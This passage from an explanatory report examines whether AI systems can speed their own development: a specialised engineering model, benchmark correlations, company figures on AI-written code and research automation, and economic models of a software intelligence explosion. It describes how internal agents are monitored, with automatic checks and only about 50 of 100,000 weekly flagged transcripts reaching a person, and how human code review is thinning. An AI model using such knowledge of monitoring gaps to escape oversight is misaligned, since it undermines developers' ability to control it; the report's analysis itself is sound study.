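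NatureBench Lite gives more evidence of how far the skill transfers, using ten tasks based on papers in *Nature* and related journals. They include predicting the effects of protein variants and how strongly molecules bind to zeolites, which are porous minerals. With the search again held fixed, the base model matched or beat the published result on five tasks, and Frontis-MA1 did so on seven. The base model beat the published result by more than 10 per cent on two tasks, and Frontis-MA1 on three. These gains are encouraging, but a difference of one or two tasks out of ten could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 matched the published results on all ten. Frontis-MA1, a small specialised model, was close to the best general models on Kaggle problems, which resemble its training tasks, but well behind the best of them on these less familiar tasks.

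Frontis-MA1 shows that targeted training can add a lot of engineering skill to a fairly small model. It doesn't show that narrow training is enough, because the base model had already learned from a broad range of material and another general model wrote the training examples. It also doesn't show that the resulting skill is narrow, because both benchmarks test data modelling and neither measures how the training affected the model's ability in other subjects, such as history or French.

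Frontis-MA1 also did not train its own successor. Yang and colleagues say that it improves other machine-learning programs rather than language models, and that the search program stays largely fixed. They also say it is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. This is not surprising, since its training rewards only measured scores.

### Whether one ability explains the scores

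If a single general ability underlies all of a model's skills, a developer can make it a superhuman engineer only by making it better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "deep" world. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, which is closer to the contingent world. Early language models seemed closer to the deep world, since training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

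Epoch AI used principal component analysis to see how much benchmark scores have in common. The method first finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In data from the 39 benchmarks behind Epoch's capabilities index, that sum accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The benchmark closest to machine-learning engineering is WeirdML, in which models write code to learn from unusual data sets. Its weight was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for graduate-level science questions and 0.27 for a test of common-sense puzzles, which suggests that it does not measure a wholly separate skill.

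The second sum was much weaker and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Claude, and Claude models took the top five places. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

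A simpler measure is the rank correlation between two benchmarks, which is 1 if they put the same models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Coding scores therefore predict other scores nearly as well as they predict each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise finds that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlate positively across models released between 2019 and 2025.

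These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures and warns that benchmarks may rank models less consistently when the models' release dates are close together. Its principal component analysis may also make the scores look more alike than they are, because most models were never run on most tests and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar entries.

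Researchers disagree on how many underlying abilities AI systems have. *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on measuring what AI systems can do, cites one study that found three factors, another that found one, and an Epoch AI analysis that found two. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in which models people test and to benchmark sets that cover too little. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

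A high correlation also does not rule out a model that is strong in only one field. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score on its index despite being very capable in its own field. Few developers have tried to build such a model at the frontier, so the existing scores mostly reflect what developers chose to build. A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves.

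### What learning to code does for other abilities

Researchers have run that test for programming in general, with mixed results. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which training on code, either during pre-training or afterwards, improved reasoning on problems unrelated to programming. One explanation is that code is more consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary prose and builds complicated operations out of simple ones. A model that learns to track the value of a variable through a program might get better at tracking who has the keys in a story.

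*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites mixed evidence on whether training on code improves other skills. One earlier study found that code helps models keep track of entities in a text, while another found no benefit on tests taken from cognitive psychology. The design of the experiment matters a good deal, because if researchers replace some of the prose with code, the model reads less prose, which could hide a benefit. If they add code and keep all the prose, the model gets more data in total, which could produce a benefit that has little to do with code. The paper therefore compares both designs.

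If these benefits are real, training a model only to program may also make it somewhat better at general reasoning. But better reasoning about stories and logic puzzles falls far short of superhuman skill in persuasion or biology, so this evidence does little to weaken the third premise.

### What engineering needs from elsewhere

The case against separability is stronger given what machine-learning engineers have to know. They read task descriptions and papers in ordinary language, use statistics to tell a gain from luck, and need to understand where their data come from. In one MLE-bench competition, the task is to predict the properties of transparent materials that conduct electricity. Frontis-MA1 reached its better result by combining a program that could read irregular data files, which takes programming skill, with another that used the properties of the atoms and the volume of the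 crystal's repeating unit, which takes knowledge of physics. The error on the hidden test data was 11 per cent lower than in a run with an older search program, which kept repairing one line of solutions.

It might also be hard to learn the skill without first learning others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with small networks and strings of bits. Part of each string indicated which of four groups of four bits to look at, and the network had to decide whether those groups contained an even or odd number of ones. Of 40 networks that practised on single groups as well as on all four together, 27 learned the combined task. None of 40 networks that practised only the combined task had learned it after two billion examples. Practising on single groups probably helped because a network can learn the small tasks first and then combine the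 answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. But machine-learning engineering probably does depend on simpler skills. Yang and colleagues did not start with random parameters, and nobody would expect a network that did to learn English, algebra and Python from 5,758 Kaggle-style tasks.

General models also dominate the rankings. In spring 2026, the best agents not flagged for leaked answers on the MLE-bench leaderboard, which Chan and colleagues maintain, ran on general models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The best unflagged agent with a coding model, GPT-5-Codex, won medals in 48.4 per cent of attempts, 13 points behind the leaders. But agents that mainly used the general version of GPT-5 won medals in only 39.6 and 35.1 per cent. All of these agents had different scaffolds, so neither comparison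 isolates the effect of the model. The rankings also reflect differences in spending, because developers spend most on models they can sell to everyone, and nobody has published a specialised engineering model trained on a comparable budget.

Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly people define the skill. Lambert thinks the kind of research agents can automate is too narrow to matter as much as enthusiasts expect. He argues that agents will do well at optimising one measure, but that the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. The figure is his impression rather than a measurement, but the trade-off is real. A specialised model can learn machine-learning engineering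 if that means raising a fixed score, as Frontis-MA1 did, but the score covers only part of what developers want. Defining the skill as making a better general assistant makes it broader, because the engineer then has to understand many of the things the assistant should be good at.

### Removing everything else from a coding model

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) roughly tests what happens when a strong coding model loses everything that machine-learning engineering does not need. Jha used two models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the base of Frontis-MA1. This mixture-of-experts model has 256 subnetworks, or experts, in each of its 40 layers. Jha ran it on a mixture of 70 per cent programming and 30 per cent general text, measured how much each expert contributed, and deleted the half that contributed least in each layer.

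The pruned model still solved 89.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 89.0 per cent before pruning. On a second set, MBPP+, its score fell from 77.2 to 72.8 per cent. Its perplexity rose by 2 per cent on code and by 131 per cent on general chat. Pruning therefore seems to have done most of its damage outside programming, although Jha also shows that perplexity can be a poor guide to what a pruned model can do. When only a quarter of the experts were left, the HumanEval+ score dropped to 78.7 per cent.

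Much of the model was evidently unnecessary for writing short programs, but the part that remained was not a separate programming module. Jha also tried ranking experts by the ratio of their contribution to programming to their contribution to general text, which should favor specialists in code. Performance fell as Jha gave the ratio more weight, because the model also needed experts that contribute heavily to any kind of text.

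Michaud and colleagues found even less separation when they removed individual neurons from a billion-parameter language model and kept training it on Python files. After enough training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. Their method was simple, and a better one might find more separation. They suggest that if a general model's breadth comes from many separate circuits, each for its own task, researchers should be able to transfer the relevant ones to a narrow model. They also suggest that a narrow model may struggle to match a general one if that breadth comes from a single unified algorithm.

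Short Python exercises are also much easier than machine-learning engineering, so the thought experiment has to go further than Jha's tests. Writing the attention kernel takes knowledge of GPUs, arithmetic and numerical precision, and enough English to understand the request, so the developer could delete a great deal, including history, medicine and poetry. For the data filter, the developer would have to keep history, because the engineer must be able to tell a good page about the Roman Republic from a bad one. An engineer who trains a model to give health advice has to recognise good advice, and one who trains it to write stories needs some idea of what makes a story good.

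The specialised model could leave some of these judgements to a general model, much as Yang and colleagues used other language models to check tasks and select training examples. The specialised model could then remain fairly narrow, but the system as a whole would have broad knowledge. The system still would not need superhuman ability in history or medicine. A developer can filter history pages without being a great historian, at least until the aim is a model that surpasses the best historians.

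The developer cannot delete the ability to train models. The stripped-down model could train a copy of itself on medical textbooks or historical archives and restore some of what the developer had removed. The model's competence might therefore stay narrow only until someone gave it that task and the chips to carry it out.

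## What AI developers report about AI-written code

AI companies already use their general models to write much of the code used to build new ones, and several have published figures on how much they write. The figures are hard to compare because Google counts code, Anthropic counts lines and also grades whole tasks, and OpenAI counts the hours its agents run.

How relevant these figures are to self-improvement depends on what the code is for. Product code runs services customers use, such as an app's payment page. Research code runs experiments and analyses their results. Training-pipeline code prepares the data, trains the model and evaluates it. Faster product work may earn a company money for more chips, but only research and training-pipeline code lead directly to a better model. Most of the published figures combine all three kinds of code.

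### Counting lines at Google and Anthropic

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google has since given figures of 50 and then 75 per cent. These figures cover the whole company, so code for Maps and Gmail counts alongside code for training Gemini. They show how quickly a large company has adopted the tools, but outsiders can learn very little from them about AI research.

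In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic's software can trace to Claude. It is probably somewhat low, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs, not people, generated.

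Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated a higher share, 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. This figure is an estimate, not a count, but it comes closer to measuring research code because researchers write many short programs that never reach production. Neither figure separates the code that trains Claude from the code that delivers it to customers.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work for longer without help.

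These two figures together show that a share above 80 per cent doesn't mean AI has taken over four-fifths of what engineers used to do. If every engineer still wrote as many lines by hand as in 2024 and Claude added seven times as many, total output would be eight times as high and Claude's share would be 87.5 per cent, although people had handed over none of their old work. That isn't quite what happened, since one Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

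Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it did not save four years of labour. The fixes were to product code, so they made the service more reliable but did not improve the next model.

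Lines of code also differ in how much effort they take. For the data filter described earlier, an engineer might spend three days deciding what counts as a good page and interpreting the trial runs, and two days writing the program. If Claude writes 950 of the 1,000 lines and cuts the two days to an hour or two, the job still takes a little over three days. AI then writes 95 per cent of the code and makes the project about 1.6 times as fast.

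The share of lines written by AI can also understate what AI contributes. In a separate staff survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and to learn how the codebase works. Explaining an unfamiliar program or deleting code that causes trouble can save hours without adding a line.

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and considers the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. It doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they produce, so they have no obvious reason to pad their code, but agents can produce long programs with little human effort. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion changes to code in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that rate the yearly total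 would be about fourteen times as high, though the amount of useful software being produced has probably not grown as much.

### How much more staff think they produce

Employees can also estimate how much AI helps them, which avoids the problem of counting lines. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimates should exclude work like the 800 fixes.

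This figure is more relevant to the argument than the share of merged lines, because it comes from people who do research. It is half the rise in lines per engineer, which also fits Anthropic's view that line counts overstate the gain. However, the respondents had to imagine doing their current jobs without AI, and some had probably not worked that way for a year or more. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and controlled studies have found that programmers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also points to earlier evidence that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

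According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers came from informal Slack polls and interviews. They are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, so they aren't directly comparable with the median of four from March. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year before.

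### When reading code takes longer than writing it

At most software companies, a second engineer reads each change before it enters the codebase. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code. If everyone now produces eight times as much code and engineers review it just as carefully, reviewing takes eight hours, the entire working day. The company then has to slow down, read less carefully or find another way to check the code.

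Anthropic says that it has run into this problem and that human review has become a new bottleneck. Every proposed change now goes first to an automated reviewer, also Claude, that looks for bugs and security flaws. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool helps, but it would not have caught the other two-thirds. A reviewer built on the same model as the author may also miss the same mistakes the author makes, and people would then still have to look for them.

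Review also takes longer when people can't follow the code. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The company expects it to be better than human code within a year. If it is, reviewers may trust it enough to check only a sample, which would save time but leave fewer people who know how the system works. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

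The same shortage of human attention affects the supervision of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they take effect. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

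Customers usually report bugs in product code eventually, but a training pipeline bug that raises no error may never be noticed. Review is therefore especially valuable for training code, which is also the code that matters most to the argument about AI self-improvement. A company that skips review to keep up with its agents could lose some of the speed it has gained.

### Models that work on training runs

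A few of the companies' examples do come from the training pipeline. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster of chips. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

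Anthropic gives this as an example of its most open-ended category of task, in which Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Part of the rise could come from staff learning which tasks to give Claude, but probably not most of it. Diagnosing a crash is easier to check than much other work on training. Unlike a silent bug, this failure was visible to everyone, and Claude could test each explanation by changing a setting.

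OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes this coding model as the company's first to have been "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to help develop and release later ones. The table groups the uses OpenAI lists by type of work.

| What staff used Codex for | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Training pipeline |
| Tracking patterns over the course of training | Training pipeline and research |
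| Building tools to show how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier ones | Research |
| Measuring from session logs how often the model had to ask for clarification | Research on the product |
| Adapting the scaffold to the new model | Mainly product |
| Finding out why the service so rarely reused stored calculations | Product |
| Adding and removing GPUs as customer traffic changed | Product |

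Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls it an overstatement to say that Codex built itself, as some headlines did, because other software companies also use AI to manage releases, debug programs and handle test results. OpenAI did not claim that the model chose its training data, devised its training method or decided when it was good enough. But the argument that coding skill drives AI self-improvement applies even to ordinary debugging, if it speeds up the training of a better model. The size of that contribution is harder to judge, because OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the time saved.

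GPT-5.3-Codex is also weak evidence for a narrow route to self-improvement because, whatever it contributed to its own training, it could do more than program. OpenAI built it by combining the programming ability of one earlier model with the reasoning and professional knowledge of another, and presents it as a step towards a general-purpose agent. It matched GPT-5.2, the more general of its predecessors, on a test of office work from 44 occupations.

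### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

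Agent use at OpenAI had grown by mid-August. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, whereas before June their total running time had been lower than the human total.

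The 3.1 figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours solving a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the number reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. One person may also run several agents on the same problem and keep only the best result.

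OpenAI's evidence on whether the agents succeed is more informative. An automatic classifier judged the outcomes of tasks where it could and grouped those tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at, say, 70 per cent of tasks of that length, they would have completed fewer than 35 per cent without help. OpenAI's definition mentions even longer tasks, lasting several days, and the company found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

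The result is compatible with the word "intern", because an intervention may be a single sentence, human interns need supervision too, and the definition includes human direction. Such direction might also prevent the hasty conclusions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents drew. But the supervisor's time then limits how many such projects the company can run.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, using Epoch AI's six categories. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. This breakdown is more relevant to the argument than any company-wide share of code, because it leaves out most product work. But like a count of lines, it measures the amount of text, and planning would produce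 little text even if agents did a lot of it. For example, a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, even if the project's code would take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence of how much planning agents do.

Other signs suggest that agents remove real delays. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its compute supply has also grown a great deal, so agents may account for only part of the increase. It doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these numbers.

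### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from 17 September 2026, introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure more directly how much of the company's research is done by AI. The index covers only AI R&D, so it leaves out most of the product code that inflates other figures.

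The index uses the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI applied to its list of research tasks, with grades written AL0 to AL5. In *AI is now building AI*, an article for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, Raj writes that AI "collaborates" at AL3, under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, according to Mint, an AI would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

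By this measure, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's research work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Over 90 per cent of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26 per cent that Claude led leaves more than 64 per cent at AL3, where AI did a lot of the work but a person still directed it closely.

The sharp rise since February may make progress look more sudden than it was, because the scale has thresholds. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to AL4 within a few months. Progress through the next few levels may be slower or faster, depending on how many tasks are close to the next threshold.

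Anthropic produced the ratings by having its own models examine internal records of the work, including Slack messages and other documents. These records have an advantage over a survey because people made them while working, not in answer to a question about productivity. But a researcher who thinks of an experiment and silently rejects it leaves no record, so the method may miss some of the judgement people contribute. Claude may also overestimate or underestimate how much of a task it did. And as with Epoch AI's original list of tasks, the share of work at AL4 doesn't show whether that work was important to the next model.

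The absence of any work at AL5 is good evidence that Anthropic has not reached full recursive self-improvement, but it does not show that little has changed. In its review of the February risk report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A laboratory where people spend an hour directing work that used to take them a week could move much faster even if every task remained at AL3 or AL4.

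Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic benefits from favorable figures because it sells the tools they describe, and it was preparing to list its shares on the stock market when METR published a review of its research in November 2026. METR's reviewers had access to internal data and staff and were free to publish their main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

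ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. He said METR found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. He added that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

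## How faster engineering could speed up AI progress

A company's engineers could become ten times as fast without its models improving ten times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments also need chips. The fourth premise, that more engineering skill yields better models sooner, depends on how much these other inputs limit research. The fifth, that gains compound, also depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Economists have formulas for both effects but disagree about the numbers to use in them.

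### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to work that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of them for engineering. If agents make engineering ten times as fast, the six weeks shrink to 0.6 and the other four stay the same, so the project takes 4.6 weeks and is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the project would take four weeks, so the speedup can never exceed 2.5 times. For the same reason, doubling the speed of attention lets a company do only 11 per cent more training in the same time.

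The law assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before, which can be too pessimistic. For example, three engineers might have written code for six weeks before one researcher spent four weeks interpreting the results. With faster coding, the engineers have time to help the researcher. If together they finish the interpretation in two weeks, the project takes 2.6 weeks instead of ten, a speedup of 3.8. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe an extreme case in which AI can do 95 per cent of research tasks. People can then all work on the last 5 per cent, which get 20 times as much human effort as before. How much this helps depends on how good the engineers are at the remaining tasks.

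Faster coding can also change which experiments a team runs. When a data filter took weeks to write, the team might have built only the one that seemed most promising and given it a large trial. If a filter takes an hour, the team can build ten, try them all on tiny models and save the large trial for the best. It can also write thorough tests that catch a silent bug before a two-week training run. Both changes reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, which is assumed to be fixed when Amdahl's law is applied.

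But the law overestimates the speedup if faster engineering makes more work for somebody else. If checking the agents' code adds a week, the project takes 5.6 weeks instead of 4.6, and the speedup falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

### Chips as a second input

To include compute, economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on compute *K* and research labour *L*, it is

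*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Y* is the effective amount of research, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per worker. When σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*).

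The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The highest result is about 2.4 times the lowest with ten times the labour, and more than 130 times the lowest with a thousand times the labour. The elasticity therefore matters only moderately for the fourth premise, since extra labour helps at least somewhat in every row. It matters a great deal for the fifth, because an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the total gain from adding automated researchers.

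Some engineering also increases the useful amount of compute, an advantage this formula does not show. A faster kernel, for example, lets the same chips run more experiments. If agents supply ten times the labour and also double the number of experiments the chips can run, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises 3.3 times, compared with 1.8 times from the extra labour alone. These savings run out once the code uses most of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

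### How far researchers can replace chips

Nobody has measured this elasticity well. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a value of 1 and notes that companies might need to invest much more in scientists if the true value is lower.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute. They measured how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their main model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute quite easily. Their alternative model gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without more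 experiments.

The two models lead to different conclusions because they define the second input differently. In the main model, it is raw compute, whose price fell sharply compared with wages. In the alternative, it is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Under the main model, this suggests that they were using cheaper compute in place of people, whereas under the alternative it suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

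The data are too poor to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. They estimated research compute by applying one ratio to every company and year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. In the alternative model, using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so that model's estimate deserves very little weight. The main estimate uses better data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

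Other people borrow estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7, from US manufacturing, to argue that a lack of compute would soon stop any acceleration that came from software alone. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If research labor and compute are given equal weights, this range implies that unlimited researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100.

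Forethought, a research organisation, thinks these figures make chips look like a tighter limit than they are. Most of the studies compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can use small trial runs to predict how large ones will turn out, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

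These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed figures, but they don't yield a better one. Forethought itself guesses an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It bases this judgement on thinking about what unlimited researchers could do and on talking to people in the field. Someone who finds a tenfold limit plausible has little reason to accept the estimate.

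### Whether experiments have to be large

The dispute is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Sceptics say that ideas need testing on models close to the size of the largest ones, and that a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of such tests. More efficient algorithms let it run more experiments on models of a given size, but they also make the largest models more capable, which raises the level of capability that experiments need to match.

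Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also expect automated researchers to waste less compute, for example by finding design flaws before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear.

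This evidence counts against the claim that every idea must be tested on a frontier-sized model. It is weaker for ideas whose effect changes with size, such as a data filter that helps a small model and harms a large one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may learn little from experiments on models the size of GPT-3 once the best models are vastly larger. Engineers can probably test a faster kernel with little compute at any scale, so a shortage of compute should slow this kind of engineering less than it slows research on how models learn.

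### When gains compound

Gains compound only if each improvement helps bring about the next one sooner. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a model in which a fixed stock of chips runs one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce grows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress keeps a constant pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

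To state this generally, let *r* be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, and it has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. One doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research, twice as many automated researchers are now available to do it. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

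2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | As long as the last | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 12 days | 100 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long as the last | 5 days | 73 days |

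At *r* = 1.5, all future doublings take a total of 145 days, so the formula predicts infinite progress in less than five months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* has to fall as software approaches that limit. The formula can describe a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating for a while without more chips or people.

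In the row for 0.7, the fifth premise is false, yet software still becomes 32 times as good in ten months. Eth and Davidson guess that this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today with the help of more and better chips. A company could therefore see very rapid progress for a year after automating its research, even if that progress was already slowing down.

### How large *r* is

To estimate *r*, researchers compare growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Image-recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4 for *r*, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5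 for programs that solve logic problems.

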